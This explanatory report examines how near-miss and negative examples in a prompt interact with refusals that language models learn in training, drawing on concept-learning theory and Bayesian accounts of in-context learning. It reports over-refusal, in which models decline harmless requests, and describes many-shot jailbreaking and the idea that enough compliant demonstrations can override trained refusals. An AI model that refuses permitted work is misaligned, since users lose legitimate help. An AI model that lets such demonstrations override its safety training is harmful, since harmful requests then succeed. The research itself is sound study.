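# Near-miss and negative examples in context and their effect on trained refusals

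## What are negative examples, near misses and trained refusals?

A large language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating the step. The text it works from is called its context and consists of the user's request, the earlier turns of the conversation, any standing instructions from the company that runs the service (the system prompt), and any examples someone has added.

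The model's output also depends on its weights, the billions of numbers fixed during training. Developers train models to decline requests judged harmful, and this learned tendency, called a trained refusal, is stored in the weights. Examples are in the context, where anyone who writes a prompt can change them. The examples and the trained refusal can favor different responses. This report focuses on prompts whose examples show both wanted and unwanted responses.

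### Examples in the context

A demonstration, or shot, is a request paired with its response in a prompt. The change in behaviour that demonstrations cause is called in-context learning. Suppose the editor of a village newsletter wants every notice in the same style. She pastes three raw messages into a prompt, each followed by the finished notice. A rambling message about a seed swap, for example, becomes "Seed swap. Sat 4 May, 10:00. Church hall." When she adds a fourth raw message, the model writes a notice in the same style, although she never told it to drop the verbs or use the 24-hour clock.

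A model can learn from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2025) gives the example of a prompt that pairs strawberry with red and banana with yellow, after which a model can supply the colour of a plum. This learning happens in the network's activations, the temporary values it computes while processing the prompt. The paper contrasts it with in-weight learning, the slow adjustment of the weights in response to errors, which is how a model acquires its refusals.

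A handful of demonstrations is enough to convey format and tone. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide to its Claude models, suggests three to five and warns that they should vary, or the model may pick up an unintended pattern. An unfamiliar rule takes far more. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) tested four models from 2023 and 2024 on nine tasks, such as deciding whether a binary string holds an even number of zeros, and used artificial alphabets to keep the models from relying on what they already knew. Average accuracy peaked at 50 to 100 examples, and it fell when the test items came from a different distribution than the examples. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning meets the mathematical definition of learning but is not a robust form of it. Refusing and complying are arguably more like format and tone than like an unfamiliar rule, since a safety-trained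 model can already do both and the examples only need to make one more likely.

The editor's three notices are positive examples, cases shown as fitting the rule. They fit many possible rules, or hypotheses. Perhaps she dislikes exclamation marks, or perhaps these three events just didn't call for one. She can settle it by adding "Seed swap! Sat 4 May, 10:00. Church hall." and marking it wrong. This is a negative example, a case shown as not fitting the rule. Only the punctuation has changed, so that must be the fault. A negative example this close to a positive one is called a near miss, a term from the computer scientist Patrick Winston's work on learning around 1970.

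### How a model learns to refuse

Pre-training on large amounts of text enables a model to continue almost any passage, including harmful ones. Developers then train it further to act as an assistant, and most refusals come from this later training.

The usual first step is supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects requests paired with target answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make each target answer more probable. To teach refusal, the developer includes harmful requests whose target answer is a polite refusal. These can be a small share of the data. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three open models on 20,000 ordinary pairs and 1,000 harmful requests with refusals. Two of the models then refused more than 90% of harmful test requests, and the smallest refused more than 75%. As a side effect, the models also refused more than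 20% of harmless requests that merely look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

Such requests are borderline prompts, and refusing them is over-refusal. Lu and colleagues attribute over-refusal to the fact that teaching a model to refuse one request also makes it more likely to refuse similar ones. The increase is roughly proportional to the similarity between the requests, which they measure by comparing how each request affects the model's weights. Harmful and borderline prompts were highly similar by this measure throughout training, so learning to refuse harmful prompts also made the model more likely to refuse borderline ones. Developers can adjust the balance between safety and usefulness. The training objective in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives weight α to harmful requests paired with refusals and 1 − α to harmless requests paired with answers.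 A larger α favours safety but makes the model somewhat less useful.

Fine-tuning of this kind trains the model to imitate good answers without showing it worse ones for comparison. Other methods learn from comparisons. According to the short history in *RISA* (2026), OpenAI trained InstructGPT by fine-tuning it on demonstrations, building a separate reward model from people's rankings of answers, and then using reinforcement learning to make highly rewarded answers more frequent. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the reward model and trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse responses. Preference optimisation is the general name for training on such pairs.

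The training method affects how a model refuses. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models by several methods and tested them on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, some of them disguised. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 65.5% of these requests before safety training, 34.3% after supervised fine-tuning and 1.2% after a preference method called ORPO. Its over-refusal rate was 6.0% before safety training, 59.6% after fine-tuning and 34.4% after ORPO. The comparison is imperfect because ORPO needs paired responses and so used a different, smaller training set. The gap between the two methods on StrongREJECT was much narrower for Qwen3-8B (7.4% against 3.8%).

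Newer training has moved away from treating each request as a yes-or-no decision. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe OpenAI's older approach in these terms and call it brittle, because the same question could get a full answer in one wording and a flat refusal in another. For GPT-5 they kept fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, but changed the reward to the product of two scores between 0 and 1, one for safety and one for helpfulness, so an unsafe answer earns nothing however helpful it is. A safe answer that offers general information, or a refusal that suggests an alternative, can still score well.

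Refusals in current models are strong but not absolute. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of single harmful requests without a system prompt, and to 99.53% with the claude.ai website's system prompt. Over-refusal was 0% without the prompt and 0.34% with it. The weights were identical in both conditions, so instructions in the context alone cut the failure rate from about 5.3% to 0.5%.

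Other contexts are meant to get past refusals. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs", where "direct" means that the attacker is the model's user. Demonstrations can be used this way, most notoriously in many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a prompt with dozens or hundreds of examples of compliance.

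### How researchers measure compliance

In most experiments, researchers give a model a set of harmful requests, have a second model, the judge, classify the answers, and count the results. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) ran each of 1,404 harmful requests with two random draws of demonstrations, giving 2,808 answers per condition. Their compliance rate is the share of answers that are not refusals, so if the judge finds 2,106 refusals, the rate is 25%.

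The formula counts every non-refusal as compliance, even if the answer is useless. It also leaves the judge to decide how to classify responses that both refuse and comply. Anthropic's testers often saw the model decline the explicit request and then give related practical details. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) instructs the judge to count a disclaimer followed by the harmful content as an answer. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) has the judge answer two separate questions, whether the response declines and whether it gives usable harmful help. This design is better because a vague or evasive reply can score no on both.

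Simple keyword matching handles mixed answers poorly. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) rejects it because it misses soft refusals and partial help, and uses two judges from different model families instead. The over-refusal figures from Nguyen and colleagues rely on string matching, so they are best treated as approximate. In *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), judges recognised refusals well but wrongly gave high harm scores to replies that announce a step-by-step guide and then stop. One judge still scored these replies at 0.961 out of 1 when explicitly told to treat them as harmless. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges detect violence better than unsafe financial advice, so the mix of test requests also affects the results.

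In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026), replacing the main judge with any of three alternatives shifted the measured compliance rate for harmful requests by at most 0.65 percentage points. The alternatives agreed with the main judge on 85% to 91% of the compliance labels, but disagreements on single answers can largely cancel out in the total. This kind of noise might explain a change of one or two points in compliance, but not a jump from 10% to 60%.

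Experimenters can skip sampling by computing the probability that the model gives to a chosen answer. This is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each conditional on the request and the tokens before it. Lu and colleagues define refusal probability as the total probability of a preset list of refusals, and tracked it during training. For an ordinary harmless prompt, it rose to about 10% in the early and middle stages. An experimenter who always took the most likely answer could have missed this rise. The list leaves out refusals that are worded differently. Also, a high probability for a compliant opening does not guarantee that anything harmful follows.

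In work on jailbreaks, and in the rest of this report, "compliance" means answering the harmful request. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) uses the word differently. Its compliance rates for OpenAI's models measure how often answers follow the company's rules of conduct, so a well-judged refusal counts as fully compliant. A judge scores each answer from 1 to 7 five times, and the answer passes if its median score is 6 or 7.

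### Four kinds of "negative example"

People who write about prompts use "negative example" to mean at least four different things. They are easier to tell apart using a harmless policy, such as one where a museum's help desk assistant must decline to put a price on visitors' belongings but may answer anything else. In this example, requests for a valuation stand in for harmful requests.

| Kind | What the prompt shows | At the museum | Rule it counts against |
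|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled error | An output marked as wrong | A reply gives last year's opening hours, with a note that they are out of date | Whatever produced that fault |
| Refusal shown as correct | A request of the forbidden sort, with a refusal as the model answer | A visitor asks what a clock would fetch; the reply declines | "Answer everything" |
| Refusal shown as a mistake | A refusal marked as wrong | A visitor asks how old the clock is; the reply declines, with a note that it should have answered | Refusing that request, and perhaps others |
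| Harmless neighbour | A permitted request that resembles a forbidden one, answered normally | A visitor asks how old the clock is; the reply dates it | "Decline anything about visitors' belongings" |

Labelled errors can also help with tasks unrelated to safety. *LC-ICL* (2026) uses them to improve information extraction, which means pulling names and relations out of text. One model attempts the extraction on sentences from the training data, another compares the attempts with the correct answers and labels the errors, and the final prompt includes a labelled failure alongside correct examples.

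A refusal shown as the correct reply is a positive example of the rule "decline such requests", even though the reply itself is a no. *PsychoSafe* (2026) treats refusals this way, using in-context learning to elicit refusals informed by psychology and then fine-tuning a model to give them unprompted.

A refusal shown as a mistake is strictly a kind of labelled error, but it needs its own name because the mistake is the refusal itself. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a user requests a business plan for a tobacco company. One response supplies the plan, and another, labelled a violation, first raises ethical questions. The second response is more a lecture than a refusal, and OpenAI writes these pairs mainly for human readers. Labelling a refusal as a mistake discourages over-refusal when the request is lawful, but directly contradicts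 safety training when the request is harmful.

The harmless neighbour causes the most confusion. It is a near miss of the category "harmful request" because it closely resembles one but lacks the harm. It is also a positive example of compliance, not a negative one, because the response complies and the prompt presents that as right. Dai and Patel made a set of harmless neighbours by having a model rewrite harmful requests into safe ones with the same general sentence structure, but their main results instead use everyday requests with no connection to safety.

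An example in which someone asks a clock's age and gets an answer could mean either that the desk answers everything or that it answers everything except valuations. Negative examples in general are ambiguous in the same way. If counterexamples in a prompt help a model infer what is wanted, enough of them might lead it to treat its trained refusals as unwanted, which would raise the compliance rate. They might instead show more precisely which requests to refuse, so that the model refuses harmful ones at least as firmly as before.

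## How does a near miss narrow what a learner thinks is wanted?

The newsletter editor needed only one wrong notice to settle the question of exclamation marks, because she had changed nothing else in it. Patrick Winston built a computer program around the same idea for his MIT doctoral thesis, *Learning Structural Descriptions from Examples*, which he finished in 1970 and published as a book chapter in 1975. A teacher showed the program scenes of toy blocks and labelled each one as an arch or not an arch, and the program built a description of an arch from the labelled scenes.

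### Winston's arch

The program records each scene as a set of parts and the relations between them. Its first arch might be two upright bricks, standing apart, with a third brick lying across the top. The record of that scene becomes the program's model of an arch, but it doesn't yet mark which details matter. The program then looks for differences between the model and each new scene.

If the new scene is also an arch, the differences can't matter. For example, given an arch with a wedge on top, the program replaces "brick" with a broader class that includes wedges. If the new scene is not an arch, at least one difference must be the reason. When the teacher lays the top brick on the ground, one relation is missing, so the program requires the top to rest on the uprights. When the teacher instead leaves the top in place and pushes the uprights together, there is one new relation, so the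 program adds a rule that the uprights must not touch.

Both steps work because only one difference can explain why the scene is not an arch. If the teacher had moved the top brick and pushed the uprights together in the same scene, the program could not have worked out which change ruined the arch. Barnwell (2018) points out in *Using Near Misses to Teach Concepts to a Human Intelligence System*, a thesis that Winston supervised, that Winston's program could learn from a positive example with any number of differences, but only from negative examples that were near misses.

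Barnwell's own program, STUDENT, learns concepts from sentences instead of blocks. In its first example of revenge, Mary harms Sue, and this causes Sue to harm Mary. After this example, STUDENT rejects the same story with John in Sue's place. After two more positive examples, one with a new avenger and one with a new offender, it accepts anyone in either role. But it also wrongly accepts a story in which Sue harms Mary back by accident. After the teacher marks this story as not revenge, STUDENT also rejects accidental harm between Alice and Bob.

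Barnwell counts a negative example as a near miss if the program currently accepts it and exactly one change to the model would make the program reject it. Whether an example is a near miss therefore depends on the learner's current model. If STUDENT had already excluded accidents, it would have learned nothing from the last story.

### Keeping every rule that still fits

Winston's program kept a single model and revised it as it saw examples. In *Version Spaces*, Mitchell (1977) proposed keeping every rule that agrees with all the examples so far and deleting rules when new examples contradict them. The remaining rules form the version space. The learner never has to undo a guess because it doesn't commit to one. Mitchell used the method in Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules for chemical spectroscopy.

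The simplest way to do this is to list every possible rule and cross out each one that misclassifies an example, but as Eastern Michigan University's *Concept Learning* notes, that only works for a short, finite list. Mitchell's algorithm, candidate elimination, stores only the edges of the version space, which are the most specific and most general rules that fit the examples. Every rule between these edges also fits, according to the textbook chapter *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*. Positive examples make the specific edge more general, and negative examples make the general edge more specific. Learning is complete when the edges meet at a single rule. A version of Winston's program from the University of Edinburgh works this way. Its lower description starts as a copy of the first arch, its upper description starts empty, and it keeps prompting for arches and near misses until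 the two descriptions match.

Mitchell's lecture slides for his textbook *Machine Learning* use a small example about the days on which someone enjoys a sport:

| Feature | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | Sunny | Sunny | Rainy | Sunny |
| Air | Warm | Warm | Cold | Warm |
| Humidity | Normal | High | High | High |
| Wind | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Water | Warm | Warm | Warm | Cool |
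| Forecast | Same | Same | Change | Change |
| Enjoyed? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Each rule fixes some of the six features and leaves the rest open. Sky can take three values or be left open, and each of the other five features can take two values or be left open, so there are 4 × 3⁵ = 972 rules, not counting one that rejects every day. Only six agree with all four days: "sunny", "warm", "sunny and warm", "sunny with strong wind", "warm with strong wind", and "sunny and warm with strong wind".

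The rainy day is a negative example but a poor near miss, since it differs from the day before it in sky, air and forecast. The last day rules out the forecast as the reason for the dislike, because the person enjoyed it even though the forecast was for change. The sky, the air or both could still be the reason. Three near misses would cut the six rules to four, then two, then one, assuming the person disliked each of these days: a warm, windy day with rain, a sunny, windy day that is cold, and a sunny, warm day with a weak wind. A cold, rainy day with a weak wind would remove nothing, since all six rules already exclude it.

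### What positive examples cannot rule out

If the stricter rule is the true one, more days of enjoyable sport could never rule out the looser rule, "sunny", because every sunny, warm, windy day fits both.

E. Mark Gold turned this observation into a theorem in *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967). He treated a language as a set of strings and compared two ways of presenting it, which *Formal Learning Theory Kernel* defines exactly. A text lists every string in the language and no others, in any order and with repetitions allowed. An informant lists all possible strings and labels each as in or out of the language. The learner guesses the language after every item, and it succeeds if it eventually reaches a correct guess and never changes it.

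Suppose the possible rules are "numbers up to 1", "numbers up to 2" and so on without end, plus "all numbers", and a learner can identify every finite rule from positive examples. If it sees 1 over and over, it must at some point guess "up to 1", or it would fail on that rule. If it then sees 1 and 2 repeatedly, it must at some point guess "up to 2". Adding each new number only after the learner has made the previous guess produces a sequence that contains every number. This sequence is a proper text for "all numbers", but the learner changes its guess infinitely often and never settles. A learner that can handle all the finite rules must therefore fail on the infinite one. A learner that starts with "all numbers" and waits for a contradiction fails on the finite rules instead, because no positive example can contradict that guess.

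With an informant, the learner can avoid the problem by putting the rules in a numbered list and always guessing the first one that agrees with every label so far. Each wrong rule ahead of the true one will eventually get a label wrong, so the learner reaches the true rule after a finite number of changes and stays there.

Gold set a demanding standard, since the learner has to succeed for every possible order of examples, including orders designed to mislead it. The theorem's best-known application to real learners is an argument that children must be born with knowledge specific to language because they hear so few corrections. Johnson (2004) describes this argument and notes that views differ on what the theorem shows. A learner that only has to succeed with high probability, rather than certainty, can do much better with positive examples alone.

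### The number example

The Bayesian account replaces "still possible" and "ruled out" with degrees of belief. The learner starts with a prior for each hypothesis h, multiplies it by the likelihood of the examples under h, and rescales the results to add up to 1. These are the posteriors:

posterior(h) ∝ prior(h) × likelihood(examples | h)

In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum assumes that positive examples are drawn at random from the true concept. If a hypothesis h has |h| members and includes all n examples, their likelihood is 1/|h|ⁿ. If h excludes any example, the likelihood is 0. Among hypotheses that fit all the examples, smaller ones therefore have a higher likelihood, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. Tenenbaum calls this the size principle.

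Suppose a learner finds four rules for the numbers from 1 to 100 equally plausible: even numbers (50 members), multiples of 4 (25), multiples of 8 (12) and powers of two (7, counting 1). The first example is 16, which fits all four. The likelihoods are 1/50, 1/25, 1/12 and 1/7, and dividing each by their sum, about 0.286, gives the posteriors. The last four columns show what happens if the teacher then marks another number as not fitting.

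| Rule | Likelihood of 16 | After 16 | 16, not 37 | 16, not 10 | 16, not 12 | 16, not 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | 0.020 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiples of 4 | 0.040 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiples of 8 | 0.083 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Powers of two | 0.143 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 1 |

The near miss 24 is even, a multiple of 4 and a multiple of 8, so it eliminates those three rules. The far negative 37 eliminates none, because it fits none of the four rules.

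The learner's probability that a new number fits is the total posterior of the rules that contain it. After the learner sees 16, this probability is 0.50 for 24 and 0 for 37. The label for 24 is so informative because the learner was about as unsure as it could be about that number, whereas it was already certain that 37 did not fit. This matches Barnwell's definition of a near miss as something the learner would have accepted.

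Positive examples narrow the possible rules more slowly. It takes six that fit all four rules, such as 8, 32 and 64, to raise the probability of powers of two above 0.95. The number 1 would eliminate the other rules immediately, because it is a power of two and also odd. But if the true rule were multiples of 8, no positive example could rule out even numbers or multiples of 4, because every multiple of 8 is both. Only the size principle would count against those broader rules.

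The learner's prior also matters. Suppose the learner begins 97% sure of multiples of 8 and gives each of the other rules 1%. After 16, the probability of powers of two is about 0.02. If the learner treats labels as certain, marking 24 as wrong still raises that probability to 1, because a rule with a likelihood of zero is ruled out whatever its prior. If the learner believes that one label in ten is a mistake, the same near miss raises it only to 0.14, and a second one, 40, raises it to 0.59. By comparison, powers of two would need nine positive examples like 16 to overtake multiples of 8. A strong prior can therefore survive a near miss if the learner has some reason to doubt the label, though whether language models weigh the examples in a prompt this way is an empirical question.

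Tenenbaum tested the positive half of this account on eight people, who saw one or more numbers and rated how likely each of 30 others was to belong to the same concept. After seeing only 16, they gave ratings that varied only a little, with 8 rated more likely than 9, and 17 more likely than 87. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated powers of two near 1 and almost everything else near 0. After seeing 16, 23, 19 and 20, which follow no simple rule, they gave lower ratings to numbers farther from the examples. A Bayesian model with 5,083 hypotheses explained 91% of the variance in the ratings. A version without the size principle explained 74%, and one that used only the smallest rule that fit the examples explained 47%.

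The hypotheses in Tenenbaum's model include ranges of consecutive numbers, which the four-rule example leaves out. If a learner is also considering "between 10 and 40", 37 becomes a useful negative example because it rules that range out. Whether an example is near or far therefore depends on the rules the learner has in mind.

### Why it matters who chose the example

Teachers don't usually pick examples at random. Someone teaching "even numbers" with a single example would do better to choose 6 than 16, because 6 fits none of the other three rules. A learner who knows this can infer more from the choice of 16 than the size principle allows.

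Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, express this as a pair of equations, where d stands for the examples:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) × P(h)

In the first equation, the teacher favours examples that would lead the learner to the right hypothesis, and α sets how strongly. At α = 0, the teacher chooses at random among examples that fit that hypothesis. In the second equation, the learner applies Bayes' rule, using the probability that the teacher would choose an example under each hypothesis as the likelihood. Each side's best policy depends on the other's, so one way to solve the equations is to alternate between them until the answers stop changing.

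One round of this, with α = 1 and 16 as the only positive example, already shifts the learner's probabilities in the number example. Even numbers fall from 0.07 to 0.01, multiples of 4 fall from 0.14 to 0.07, multiples of 8 stay at 0.29, and powers of two rise from 0.50 to 0.63. The shift comes only from the added information that someone helpful chose 16.

Shafto and colleagues tested the theory on 73 undergraduates with a rectangle game, in which a teacher marks points on a board as inside or outside a hidden rectangle and a learner tries to draw it. Eighteen of the students played the teacher, and in the trials described here they chose two points for each rectangle. They produced near misses without being told about them. Adjusted for area, 97% of their points outside the rectangle fell in the band closest to its edge, 3% in the middle band and none in the farthest. Of their points inside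 the rectangle, 87% were in the corners.

Learners who believed that a teacher had picked the points drew rectangles with edges close to the negative ones. Learners who picked the points themselves showed no clear tendency to do so. The theory's predictions were less accurate when learners saw one positive and one negative point. It predicts that they will draw the rectangle with the positive point near a corner, but only those who had already played the teacher did this.

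A second experiment isolated the effect of believing that a teacher chose the examples. Eighty-four people each saw three cards with a line on them and judged which other lengths of line belonged to the same category. Some were told that a teacher had selected the cards, and others that the cards were a random sample. The researchers used each description with both teachers' selections and random samples. In both cases, people who believed a teacher had selected the cards generalised less broadly.

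*Pedagogical learning* (2017) studied people who taught regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text, by giving strings that did or did not match. The teachers ordered their examples in clusters rather than choosing each one independently. An ordinary learning algorithm misses this structure because it treats each example separately, so the paper adds reasoning about the teacher to an existing algorithm to make use of it.

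However, learners who assume that the teacher is helpful can be misled when the teacher isn't. Barnwell lists several rules that a teacher has to follow for STUDENT to learn properly. One is to avoid examples with accidental features. A square is a bad first example of a rectangle, and the word "red" in red ink is a bad first example of the colour. In the number game, a trusting learner who sees 37 marked as wrong might look for a reason it was chosen and start to suspect a rule about size.

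### Do near misses help people learn?

Researchers who study instruction call a negative example a "nonexample". *Effects of negative instances in concept acquisition using a verbal learning task* (1973), an early experiment on 260 seventh-graders, concluded that negative examples are integral to learning a concept. Researchers took much longer to establish how similar negative examples should be to the positive ones.

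The most direct evidence comes from *Using must-have and can-have features to improve conceptual learning* (Williams and colleagues, 2025), a set of six experiments in the *Journal of the Experimental Analysis of Behavior*. The researchers used four sets of items, three invented and one biological. People practised, with feedback, on examples alone, examples mixed with dissimilar nonexamples, or examples mixed with similar nonexamples. Before and after practice, they took tests on items they had not practised. People were more likely to learn the concept if practice included nonexamples, and learning was most robust when the nonexamples were similar to the examples. When the researchers added new, irrelevant features to the test items, performance fell, but it fell less after practice with similar nonexamples.

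In two earlier experiments in *Effects of Nonexamples on Concept Formation* (Williams, 2021), each participant went through all three kinds of practice. Similar nonexamples generally gave the best results, but some participants learned about equally well in all three conditions, and the order of the conditions may have affected the results.

Williams and Roop (2025), in *Instruction consisting of a rule and set of examples and nonexamples*, used a method closer to Winston's. They invented a concept in which a figure has twelve features, three of them required. A video of about two and a half minutes listed the required features, showed two examples that differed in everything else, and then showed an example beside three near misses, each lacking exactly one required feature. The narrator pointed out what was missing. On the test, participants picked the correct figure out of four.

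Four people watched the video first. They had been scoring around chance, and afterwards three made at most one error in 72 trials and the fourth made four. Another four started with up to nine blocks of 24 practice trials, with feedback and a small gain or loss of money each time. None of them learned the concept from practice alone. One mastered the practised figures but did worse on new ones, which fits the finding in *Bridging the Gap* (Williams, St. Peter and Murphy, 2025) that accuracy during instruction doesn't reliably predict whether someone has learned the concept. After watching the video, all four scored perfectly.

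The study had only eight participants and no random assignment. The video also stated the rule in words, so the result can't be attributed to the near misses alone. Practice by itself failed, even though every trial showed one correct figure alongside three that each lacked a required feature. Participants saw hundreds of nonexamples close to the boundary, with accurate feedback, but without someone to point out the difference, they still didn't find the rule.

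### When near misses fail

Winston's method assumes that the learner and the teacher see the same difference. A person looking at a figure with twelve features may not notice the missing line, and a program whose descriptions leave out colour can't identify colour as the difference. A learner can also fix on the wrong feature because it correlates with the right one. In *The influence of correlations between noncritical features and reinforcement*, Song and colleagues (2021) studied adults learning to sort shapes for points, and varied whether an irrelevant feature, colour, also predicted the points. Their work suggests keeping irrelevant features from predicting reward, so that learners pick up the real rule and generalise correctly.

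When a negative example differs from a positive one in several ways, the learner can't tell which difference made it negative, as with the rainy day in Mitchell's example. STUDENT reports that it has learned nothing in such cases. A Bayesian learner can still use the example, but it will eliminate fewer rules than it would from a near miss and may need several more examples to find the right one.

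The worst failure is one the learner can't detect. Suppose the teacher's actual rule is square numbers. Both labels are correct, since 16 is a square and 24 is not, but after the near miss a learner with only the four rules above assigns probability 1 to powers of two, which is false. The learner can't detect the error until an example contradicts that last remaining rule, such as 25 given as a positive, and leaves the version space empty.

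Adding every conceivable rule to the list doesn't solve this. If any set of numbers from 1 to 100 might be the concept, the labels on 16 and 24 leave 2⁹⁸ possible sets, and exactly half of them contain 32. The same is true of every other unlabelled number, so a learner that only eliminates rules can't generalise at all. It also needs what Mitchell's slides call an inductive bias, a prior restriction or preference among rules. A near miss can only help the learner choose among the rules this bias allows.

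Even a perfect near miss leaves open how widely its lesson applies. Suppose the museum's help desk tells a visitor how old their clock is but declines to say what it's worth. The only difference is that the second question is about money. The desk might decline all questions about prices, only those about visitors' belongings, or any question whose answer could affect a sale. Adding an example in which the desk tells someone the price of a postcard in the museum shop would rule out the broadest of these readings.

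## Do language models infer a hypothesis from the examples in a prompt?

The learners in the last section started with a set of possible rules and dropped or downgraded those that fitted the examples badly. Developers train language models to predict the next token rather than to do this, and the models' ability to pick up a task from a few demonstrations is a by-product. The effect a counterexample can have in a prompt depends on how this ability works, and researchers disagree about that.

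### Working out what kind of text this is

*An Explanation of In-Context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to describe in-context learning as Bayesian inference, according to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023). Xie and colleagues start from the fact that a document usually keeps to one subject and form. A short online biography, for instance, gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model can predict the next word much better if it has inferred that the text is a biography. They call this hidden property the document's latent concept, and it has the same role as the hypothesis in the last section.

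Their example is a prompt that gives the nationalities of Albert Einstein and Mahatma Gandhi and then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". Few real documents look like this, but some concepts make it less surprising than others do. The model's prediction is an average over concepts, weighted by the posterior of each one given the prompt:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

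(The paper uses an integral instead of the sum.) Suppose the posterior is 0.9 for "this text gives nationalities" and 0.1 for "this text gives occupations", and that "Polish" has probability 0.8 under the nationality concept and 0.01 under the occupation concept. The prediction for "Polish" is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 0.72. The model doesn't have to choose a concept or put it into words to make this prediction. Further examples move the posterior towards nationalities and the prediction towards 0.8.

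Xie and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the weight of every wrong concept shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate. If a typical example is half as likely under a wrong concept as under the true one, ten examples cut the wrong concept's relative weight by a factor of about 1,000.

The conditions are strict. Each training document has to come from a hidden Markov model, a simple text generator that moves between hidden states with fixed probabilities, set by the concept, and emits a token at each. The language model must have learned the whole mixture of concepts exactly, and the concept behind the prompt must be one of those in the training data. The separator between examples, such as a line break, must not be strong evidence for any one concept, and examples must begin roughly as text does after a separator in the training data. Finally, each example has to provide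 more information about the concept than the unnatural jump from one example to the next takes away. Longer examples make this easier, because both the wording of a request and its answer are evidence about the concept.

To test whether real networks behave this way, Xie and colleagues generated about 10 million tokens of artificial text from five concepts and trained small networks on it. Accuracy rose with the number of examples in the prompt, up to 64, and with their length. In-context learning failed when the training text contained only one concept, and also when the prompt came from a concept absent from the training text. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, which fits the theory less well.

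### A formula for belief

Chat models are much more complicated than these small networks, and nobody can list their concepts. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) therefore consider only two: a target concept c, such as a particular personality, and c′, which is everything else. They assume that the model's belief in c equals the probability that it gives the answer matching c, which they can measure directly.

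Log odds are easier to work with than probabilities because separate pieces of evidence can be added together. If p is the belief in c, the log odds are log(p / (1 − p)). Log odds of 0 mean a belief of 50%, and log odds of −6 mean about 0.25%. The formula for converting back is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds)).

Bigelow and colleagues calculate the evidence by counting the labels in the prompt that disagree with each concept. Every mismatch lowers a concept's log-likelihood by the same amount, a rule they borrow from a model of how people learn concepts. If all N examples fit c and none fit c′, the evidence for c should grow in proportion to N. Earlier studies found slower growth, with each new example adding less than the one before, so Bigelow and colleagues multiply the count by a discount, N^(−α), which makes the total grow as N^(1−α).

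Their formula has one more ingredient, activation steering, in which researchers change a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations as it runs. They find the vector by recording the average activations for two contrasting sets of text and subtracting one average from the other. Adding m times this vector should shift the log odds by a constant amount for each unit of m, whatever the prompt contains. The complete formula is:

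log odds of c = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

The number b gives the log odds before any examples or steering, and so does the work of a prior. The others set the strength of steering (a), the strength of the examples (γ) and the rate at which further examples lose value (α). Belief reaches 50% when the log odds are zero, which happens at a crossover point of

N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

In a hypothetical case with b = −6, γ = 1, α = 0.5 and no steering, the log odds are −6 plus the square root of N.

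| Examples that fit c | Evidence (√N) | Log odds | Belief in c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 0.2% |
| 4 | 2 | −4 | 2% |
| 16 | 4 | −2 | 12% |
| 25 | 5 | −1 | 27% |
| 36 | 6 | 0 | 50% |
| 49 | 7 | 1 | 73% |
| 64 | 8 | 2 | 88% |
| 100 | 10 | 4 | 98% |

The first 16 examples raise belief by 12 percentage points, and the next 20 raise it by 38. Someone who stopped at 16 might conclude that the prompt had little effect, even though evidence had been building up from the start. The crossover also depends on the starting point. Steering that lowers the log odds by 2 moves it from 36 examples to 64, and raising them by 2 moves it to 16. If trained refusals follow the same formula, safety training makes b for "comply with harmful requests" strongly negative, and demonstrations of compliance have to offset that.

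Now suppose that 9 of the 36 examples fit c′ instead of c. An appendix to the paper counts mismatches on both sides, so the evidence term becomes γN^(−α) times the difference between the number of examples that fit c and the number that fit c′. The net evidence is (27 − 9)/6 = 3, the log odds are −3 and the belief is about 5%. The 27 fitting examples alone would have raised the belief to 31%. With this three-to-one mixture, the belief reaches 50% at 144 examples, and with an even mixture it never changes.

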